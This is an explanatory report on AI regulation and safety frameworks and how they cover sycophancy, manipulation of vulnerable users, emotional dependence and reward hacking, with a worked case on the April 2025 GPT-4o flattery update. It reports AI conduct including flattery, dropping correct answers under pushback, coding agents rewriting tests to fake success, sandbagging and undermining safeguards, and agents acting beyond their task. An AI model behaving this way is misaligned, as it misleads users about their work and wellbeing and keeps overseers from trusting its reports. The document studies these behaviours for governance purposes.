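# Harmful Propensities of AI Models Below Frontier Capability Thresholds

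## Capabilities, propensities and thresholds

An AI model can harm its users without having any dangerous skill. It may flatter them, steer them while they are in distress, keep them talking when they would do better to stop, or report that a job is done when it isn't. Chatbots and coding tools of ordinary ability do these things. Yet the safety rules that companies and governments have written for advanced AI since 2023 mostly address models that could help somebody build a weapon or attack a power grid, and many of the duties in them begin only when a model becomes that capable. Anyone who must judge whether such a rule covers flattery, or write one that does, first has to distinguish two properties that people confuse in everyday speech: a model's capabilities, or what it can do, and its propensities, or what it tends to do.

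### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when someone tries to elicit it. A propensity, or disposition, is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. If a user asks a chatbot for a false but convincing account of why a bank is about to fail, and gets one, the chatbot has shown that it is capable of writing a persuasive lie. Another user might paste in a weak business plan, ask for an opinion, and be told that the plan is brilliant. The chatbot has then shown a propensity to flatter, since the user didn't ask for flattery, and a far weaker model could have given the same answer.

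A model can have a strong capability but a weak propensity to use it, or the reverse. One model may be able to lie well but rarely do so, while another may flatter users constantly but be bad at deceiving them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Whether the system would try is a question of propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" for a systematic tendency to produce particular behaviours, and lists sycophancy among its examples. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides scoring rubrics for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power.

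### Why the tests differ

To test a model's capabilities, testers give it tools, strong prompts, more computing time and sometimes extra training, and record the best result they can get. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this capability elicitation and sets the effort at what a motivated bad actor would put in, because the aim is an upper bound on risk. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, two researchers improved performance by up to twenty times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Nobody knows how much elicitation is enough, since another technique may always raise the score, so capability tests usually err by underestimating what a model can do.

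A propensity test estimates how often a model does something when people use it normally, so strong prompting would distort the result. There is no single true rate, because the number depends on the prompts, the users, the length of the conversation and the software around the model, as well as on the model itself. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that chat models drop a correct answer under pushback on 10 to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording. Pushback over many turns overturns more answers than a single objection. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that scaffolding, the code that lets a model plan and use tools, made some models more resistant to sycophancy and others less so, with no pattern that would let a tester correct for it.

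A small change in wording can make a model much more likely to choose a harmful tool. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the instructions warned against the harmful one. Giving the harmful tools innocent-sounding names, without changing their functions or the warnings, raised the score for choosing them from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. These scenarios put models under deliberate pressure, such as deadlines and scarce resources, so the figures probably overstate how often models choose harmful tools under ordinary conditions. The study also found that a model's general capability had little to do with its propensity score, so testers cannot infer one from the other.

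There is a mathematical difference as well. Psychologists and AI researchers often model a test of ability with an S-shaped curve:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply success rises around that difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. Propensities don't behave like that, since a model can have too little of a tendency as well as too much. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

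P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b_low and b_high are the limits of the range in which it does no harm on that question, and A scales the peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, and both choices pay less on average than the even chance of $30.

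Agreement with users plausibly works the same way, because a model that never gave way would stick to its mistakes even when the user was right. This is an extrapolation, since the team tested four propensities (a preference between red and blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge) but not sycophancy. For those four, measures of capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. Most existing propensity tests are cruder. They report one average, which shifts with the mix of situations in the test, and they often use hypothetical questions where a real choice would be more informative.

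In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge current methods of testing both capabilities and propensities to be unreliable. For rule-makers, propensities differ in practice because a limit on how often a model behaves in some way is meaningless unless the rule also specifies the test conditions.

### How training shapes a tendency

Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, using an enormous collection of examples. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained as an assistant. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a score, called the reward signal, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score higher.

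The training signal only approximates what the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a learned reward captures their preferences, and the developer trains the model to increase that reward. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the learned reward reflects that preference and training can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this process from the comparisons to the finished model, and proposes a change to training that blocks the rise in agreement while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. The reward can also be flawed in coding, where it often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A program that passes without solving the problem gets the same reward as one that solves it.

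Some sycophancy is present before post-training, however. Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families, at successive stages of training, and found two behaviors with separate origins. Deference to a claim in the prompt ("I think the answer is B") was present in every base model, and base models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results may differ in larger models or in free conversation. If the pattern holds, correcting the reward signal will not be enough, because deference was present before post-training and dropping answers appeared even in versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning alone, which uses no reward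 signal.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a modest update can change a model's behaviour without changing its ability. They rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone, keeping the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the result. The warm models were on average 7.4 percentage points more likely to answer wrongly on tests of facts, medicine and resistance to disinformation. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and almost 12 when the user expressed sadness.

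Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely moved, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, and the models refused harmful requests about as often as before. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. Those versions stayed about as reliable as the originals or became more so, which suggests that the warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the loss of reliability. A written instruction to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. So a company that builds on someone else's model can also change that model's propensities, and a developer that repeated only its capability tests after such an update would see almost no change. The best-known case of such a shift in a released product is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew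 because it had made the model too flattering.

### Four behaviours

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It includes abandoning a correct answer because the user objects, praising poor work, and endorsing a plan that will hurt the person who made it.

Manipulation means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal, without that person's full awareness. A vulnerable user is a person whose age, mental state or circumstances make them easier to influence or harm. For example, a chatbot that uses a lonely teenager's guilt to stop them logging off is manipulating a vulnerable user.

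Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that harms the user's wellbeing, relationships or ability to stop using it. It is a particular concern with companion chatbots, which sustain a personal relationship with the user by design or in practice. Dependence is a condition of the user, so the relevant propensity in the model is a tendency to cause or worsen it, for example by talking the user out of seeing friends.

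Reward hacking is scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing the task as intended. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision, does this when it rewrites the tests or copies the expected answers into the program. The user receives a report of success, but the software doesn't work.

### Where capability thresholds came from

The people who devised capability thresholds had larger disasters in mind. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues wrote about harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed testing models both for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to use them harmfully. Their rule of thumb, however, was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that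 somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves. This is sensible for a pandemic weapon, since nobody wants to wait for evidence of a harmful tendency. But under this rule, capability determines whether a model is treated as highly dangerous, and propensity is considered afterwards, in deciding whether the model is safe to release.

Companies adopted the idea in their policies within months. In these policies, a capability threshold is a preset level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework later that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined afterwards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by December 2025,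 and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Developers deliberately kept these frameworks narrow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several of them belong, explains the reasoning in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Such frameworks suit risks that a new model makes markedly worse than existing tools do, that could be severe and large in scale, that have a credible path to extreme harm, and that could strike at once or be impossible to reverse. Flattery fits these criteria badly because it does harm one conversation at a time, mostly without catastrophe, and a developer can often undo the update that caused it. The Forum adds that many developers have other policies for other risks, so a risk left out of a framework has not necessarily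 been forgotten, though those policies may not be binding.

Legislators then took the same approach. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law presumes a model to be highly capable. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and developers of models above it must assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models (CSET, 2025). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. All of these regimes are capability-gated, meaning that their relevant duties begin only when a model reaches a capability or compute threshold.

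*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, argues that high capability does not amount to high risk and that a model short of the frontier may still be risky. Vanschoren would add tests of harmful propensities to the capability trigger. To save money, however, he would keep the more rigorous tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. A companion chatbot with modest capabilities could therefore miss those tests unless companionship counted as a high-risk use.

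### Two questions for any regime

Whether a company policy, standard or statute covers a model is a separate question from whether it covers a particular behaviour of that model. Coverage of the model depends on triggers such as computation, tested ability or the size of the developer, while coverage of the behaviour depends on which harms the duties name. A small companion chatbot usually doesn't meet the triggers. A very capable model can easily meet them and still have harmful behaviours that the duties leave out. Its developer must test whether it could help to make a pathogen or attack a network, but need not measure how often it flatters its users.

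## Checking whether a threshold reaches the model and the behaviour

Whether a regime covers a harmful behaviour usually comes down to five clauses. Their names vary, but a company policy, a code of practice and a statute will each contain most of them:

1. The trigger is the condition that a model or its developer must meet before the duties begin. It may be an amount of computation, a tested ability, a revenue figure or a regulator's decision.
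2. The list of risks names the harms that the developer must assess. The definitions matter more than the headings, since "manipulation" can mean an election influence campaign in one document and a chatbot working on its own user in another.
3. The severity floor is the smallest harm that counts, often a number of deaths or dollars. Some floors count only harm from a single incident, which excludes damage that builds up one user at a time.
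4. The update clause determines which changes to a released model restart the assessment.
5. The reporting duty determines which harms the developer must tell an authority about, and how quickly.

The list of risks and the severity floor mostly determine whether a regime covers a behaviour, but the update and reporting clauses are worth checking separately because they may set a different threshold from the main duties.

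At the end of 2026, the main company policies to check are those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI has two. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own standard for the most severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its forthcoming Astra model had come close to the framework's highest level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level on 1 September, still under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI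 training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by early December, so version 2, from April 2025, is still the text to read.

The laws are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The state then amended it to follow SB 53 closely, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement is planned to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other suitable means. The relevant part of the Code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security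 Chapter*, which independent experts drafted.

### Which models meet the trigger

The EU law has the lowest compute threshold of the three, at 10^25 operations. A model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. The criteria for designation include the number of registered users and the model's reach in the EU market. Designation is therefore the only trigger here that could plausibly apply to a model of modest ability because it has a great many users. Even then, the provider's extra duties would concern only systemic risk.

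The threshold may change, so anyone checking a model near it should look up the current figure first. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs of the European Commission's drafting group wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or add measures based on capability. They also wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

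California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and count the developer's later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company is exempt from these duties even if its model is very capable.

The company policies rely mainly on tests. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and requires safeguards before releasing one that reaches a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, Google DeepMind similarly tests each new frontier model against "critical capability levels" and, in a few areas, lower "tracked" levels. If a model reaches none of them, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and release,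 reasoning that it lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

That reasoning fails for flattery, because a model can flatter users without any dangerous capabilities. Google applies the word "acceptable" only to the severe and significant risks within the framework. But a reader can't tell how a model treats a lonely user from the finding that it "reached no critical capability level".

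### A companion app built on an open model

Suppose a small company offers a companion chatbot. It has taken an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and given it a persona. The model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, about two for computing the model's output and four for working out how to correct it:

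C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is 63% of the EU threshold and about 6% of California's. The estimate covers only the main training run, but the AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so a careful check would ask the developer for the full total. The margin is fairly comfortable, since the model would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25. A model with 405 billion parameters and the same training data would come to about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but well below California's.

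The app's maker may also have fine-tuned the model. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, or about 5 trillion tokens of further training. Fine-tuning it on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each uses about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, one fifty-thousandth of that amount.

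So the rule almost never covers the kind of training that changes a chatbot's manner. Ibrahim and colleagues produced their warmer, less reliable models with a small fraction of that many conversations. If the app's maker did pass the one-third mark, the combined total would be around 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, still too little to trigger the systemic-risk duties. The maker would have to produce technical documentation and a copyright policy for its modification, neither of which concerns dependence or flattery.

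The American laws don't apply to the app either, because its maker never trained a frontier model. The company frameworks bind only the companies that wrote them. Other parts of the AI Act and state laws on companion chatbots still impose duties on the maker, whatever the model's capability.

The result changes if the maker instead rents access to a leading model from OpenAI or Google. That model probably exceeds the thresholds, so its developer has duties under most of these regimes. The remaining clauses determine whether those duties include examining what the model does to the app's users.

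### Which harms count

OpenAI tracks a capability under the Preparedness Framework only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. It must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure can remedy it.

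Emotional dependence comes closer to meeting the criteria on this list than one might expect. Researchers can measure it roughly, and a companion available to everyone at all hours is arguably new. The harm might also count as severe, because OpenAI's definition doesn't require the deaths or injuries to come from a single incident. Even a low rate of harm among hundreds of millions of users could in theory add up to thousands of grave cases. The last criterion is the main obstacle, since dependence builds slowly and a developer can retrain or withdraw the model that encourages it. A more basic problem is that the framework tracks capabilities rather than tendencies such as keeping people talking.

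OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, on the grounds that its risks did not fit the criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. The company now relies on its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also studies how its models persuade and relate to people, including the effects on emotional wellbeing. These measures may do some good, but none of them holds up a release because of a test result, as a High biological rating does. Both events that prompted the 2026 rewrite concerned hacking, so they give little reason to expect OpenAI to track persuasion again.

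OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, lists "harmful manipulation" beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The definition starts broadly, with the strategic distortion of human behaviour, but the examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The framework's general minimum is severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI sets three tiers of rising capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand.

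This seems hard to reconcile with the EU Code, which the document is meant to satisfy. For each risk that every provider must assess, the European Commission's chapter requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Harmful manipulation is one of these risks, and providers may use other criteria only for risks outside this group. The Code also requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, but OpenAI currently does so only for the other three categories. The published document is a summary, so the full version that goes to the EU's AI Office may contain more, but in the public text OpenAI names the risk without specifying what level would be unacceptable.

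Google DeepMind does set a level for manipulation, also labelled exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in additional harm at a severe scale. Google classes this as a misuse risk, which it defines as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. A chatbot that plays on a teenager's guilt with no threat actor involved does not fit this definition well. The 2026 version added lower, tracked levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These could naturally cover everyday manipulation, but so far they cover only weapons and a model's ability to evade human control, though Google leaves room for more.

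Anthropic has never had a manipulation threshold. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but left those risks out because it judged them too poorly understood. The February 2026 rewrite still focuses on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research. Anthropic addresses flattery and dependence in its other work on model behaviour, which the policy does not govern.

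The EU has the widest list of risks. As CSET notes, providers must always assess weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and must then look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation (Appendix 1.4) is broader than OpenAI's. It covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, and mentions conversations of many turns in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence, which could describe a companion chatbot. But it concerns the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so one isolated user is not enough. A provider would have to argue, or a regulator insist, that a product's millions of isolated users count as a large population.

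How to apply the definition is unsettled. At its third meeting, the Commission's taskforce of companies that signed the Code discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

Harms outside the compulsory four must meet a stricter test. Under Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code, which follows the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Code lists risks to public mental health among those a provider should consider, and these could include dependence. Sycophancy and dependence can meet the conditions about impact and spread, but it is harder to show that they meet the one about capabilities,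 because ordinary models cause them too. The best counter-argument is that a more capable model flatters more convincingly and remembers more about its user, so part of the risk is specific to frontier models. Nobody appears to have tested this argument in an enforcement case.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder, extortion or theft. New York's amended law uses the same approach. Harm to a thousand users in separate conversations would not meet the threshold, however strong the evidence. Neither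 law therefore covers sycophancy, everyday manipulation or dependence.

### Where propensities enter

A regime can leave a behaviour off its list of harms and still require the developer to examine it as a possible cause of a larger harm. The EU Code goes furthest in this direction, listing propensities as sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3.2. The law firm BCLP highlights misalignment with human intent, lack of performance reliability, lawlessness and discriminatory bias from that list, which also includes a tendency to use capabilities to manipulate or deceive.

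Sycophancy and reward hacking both fit the list, although it does not name them. A coding agent that rewrites its tests, for example, is neither doing what its user intended nor performing reliably. Before release, a provider must also send the AI Office a report describing the model's propensities, the principles it should follow and its system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its replies). When gathering background information, the provider may survey or interview people about a model's effects, including those on vulnerable groups.

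Propensities have little effect on whether a provider may release a model. The European Commission's chapter requires risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" and makes adding propensities optional. It also requires evaluations of capabilities, propensities, affordances (what the model's tools and access let it do) "and/or" effects, so providers have considerable choice over what to evaluate. A provider could therefore report that a model is highly sycophantic and still release it, as long as the sycophancy does not raise any of the listed systemic risks above an acceptable level.

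Under Google DeepMind's framework, propensities matter mainly after a model has reached a capability level. Google considers them when it first decides which risks to study, and again for models that can substantially speed up AI research or that have enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. For a model with that level of stealth and awareness, Google can accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. A harmful propensity in a model below every capability level has no consequence under the framework.

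Two of OpenAI's "research categories", areas it studies without setting thresholds, concern propensities. They are sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use, and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving or sabotaging the systems that oversee the model. Reward hacking could count as evidence of either if an agent learned to fool its evaluators. But the prescribed response to undermined safeguards is a more robust safety argument for models that have already reached High or Critical capability. If a less capable agent fakes its test results, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to do anything, except perhaps discount the agent's scores.

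### What happens after an update

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an incremental update needs new testing if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Models fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect such an increase. A significant change in deployment conditions, such as a major new feature, can also restart the process, but a new personality would not.

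Google's rule has the same gap. After each round of post-training, the company checks whether the new version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, using evidence such as the model's size and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if a material increase could undermine its earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained would probably not have triggered another full assessment, since most of their benchmark scores hardly changed.

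The EU Code is better on this point. Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's propensities. If the provider made the change deliberately, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the new version. Providers must also review their wider safety framework if a model's propensities shift enough to alter its systemic risks. These clauses support the argument that a change of personality needs a safety review, but they have the usual limit that the safety case covers only systemic risks.

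Appendix 2.2 can reduce these duties by letting a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to one it has already assessed. The model must bring no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known difference that could increase the systemic risk. Differences in propensities count, so a provider that knows an update has made the model more manipulative should not use this shortcut, but a provider that never measured manipulation has no known difference to declare. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the six-monthly report otherwise required for its most capable models.

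SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report for a new model and for any existing model that it has "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. The law allows a developer to include changes in behaviour but does not require it.

### What developers must report

The EU's incident reporting rules come closest to addressing the harms of ordinary chatbots. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, a provider must send an initial report to the AI Office within 10 days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a person's death, and within 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. The European Commission's text expressly includes mental health. The model's involvement may be indirect, and a reasonably likely suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The report must describe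 the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must add a root cause analysis, including the outputs that contributed.

Harm to one person is enough to start this reporting deadline. If a user of a leading chatbot takes their own life after months of conversations in which the model discouraged them from seeking help, the provider may well have to report it, even though it never had to measure dependence beforehand. A serious incident is also another possible ground for updating the safety case. But psychological harm is rarely logged, and a provider that does not look for it may never become "aware" of its model's involvement. The Code does require providers to review police and media reports, social media posts and research for signs of incidents. However, the duty applies only to models with systemic risk, so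 it does not help users of the 70-billion-parameter companion.

California's reporting duty is faster in emergencies and much narrower. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death caused by losing control of a model or by tampering with its weights, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A coding agent that lies about its tests could fall under the deception clause only in an extreme case. New York will require reports within 72 hours.

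Voluntary disclosure may reveal more reward hacking than these laws do. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, set out how the company tracks and discloses misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct. OpenAI published it after admitting that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Agents that cheat on their tasks could reasonably qualify as misaligned, but OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it. Google promises less than OpenAI, saying that it aims to share information with governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to overall public safety.

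### Coverage of the four behaviours

The table assumes a model that has already met the regime's trigger. For the companion app built on the smaller open model, every entry would be "not covered". No entry in the table is "covered", which would mean that the developer must assess the behaviour as a harm in its own right. "Partly covered" means that the behaviour counts only above some level of capability or severity, as a cause of another risk, or after someone has come to harm. Reward hacking has the most coverage because a model that cheats may also evade control, but no regime here covers it for the harm to a customer whose software doesn't work.

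| Regime | Sycophancy | Manipulation of vulnerable users | Emotional dependence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not covered | Not covered; persuasion removed in 2025 | Not covered | Partly covered, if it undermines tests or safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not covered | Partly covered; listed without tiers, with a focus on campaigns | Not covered | Partly covered, if it amounts to evading control |
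| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Not covered | Partly covered, as misuse at severe scale | Not covered | Partly covered, once a model reaches the stealth level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered, if it bears on sabotage |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partly covered, as a source of systemic risk | Partly covered, if it affects large populations | Partly covered, mainly through incident reports | Partly covered, as a source of systemic risk |
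| California, SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered, if deception raises catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered, on similar terms to California |

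## A worked case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered its users. The company then published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The second explains in some detail how OpenAI trains and checks a model, so outsiders can trace how the flattery arose from the reward signal, passed the release checks, and reached the public.

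### The release and the rollback

According to the second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

Users noticed quickly, and VentureBeat (2025) collected examples from Reddit and X. One user proposed a joke business selling "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised their clarity and self-trust. A third said the model had openly endorsed ideas related to terrorism. These were screenshots and users' own reports, at least one from someone deliberately testing the model, so we can't infer from them how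 often ordinary users got such answers.

According to OpenAI, the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, as a stopgap, the company changed the system prompt, which takes effect without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt to control something as nuanced as disagreeing gracefully.

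### How the training produced flattery

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second account, published on 2 May, is more specific. OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once. These reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour.

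The April update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

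An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training compares two possible answers. The frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on the signal from users' ratings. The flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings and the main signal has the remaining weight, the total reward is:

R = (1 − w) × main signal + w × users' ratings

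Let w start at 0.20. The frank answer then scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.58, so training favours the frank answer. Now suppose developers are considering three changes, each of which would raise w by 0.06.

| Changes adopted | w | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.58 | Frank |
| Any one | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.60 | Frank |
| Any two | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.63 | Frank, barely |
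| All three | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.65 | Flattering |

A developer who tried the changes one at a time would see frankness win every time. The preference reverses when w passes one third. In general, it reverses at

w* = m / (m + u)

where m is the frank answer's lead on the main signal (here 0.3) and u is the flattering answer's lead in users' ratings (here 0.6). Where the main signal only slightly prefers frankness, m is small and a low weight on ratings is enough to reverse the result. As w rises, then, flattery would spread first to questions on which the main signal was nearly indifferent.

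The real training was more complicated, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account gives the actual weights or describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

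### What the release checks found

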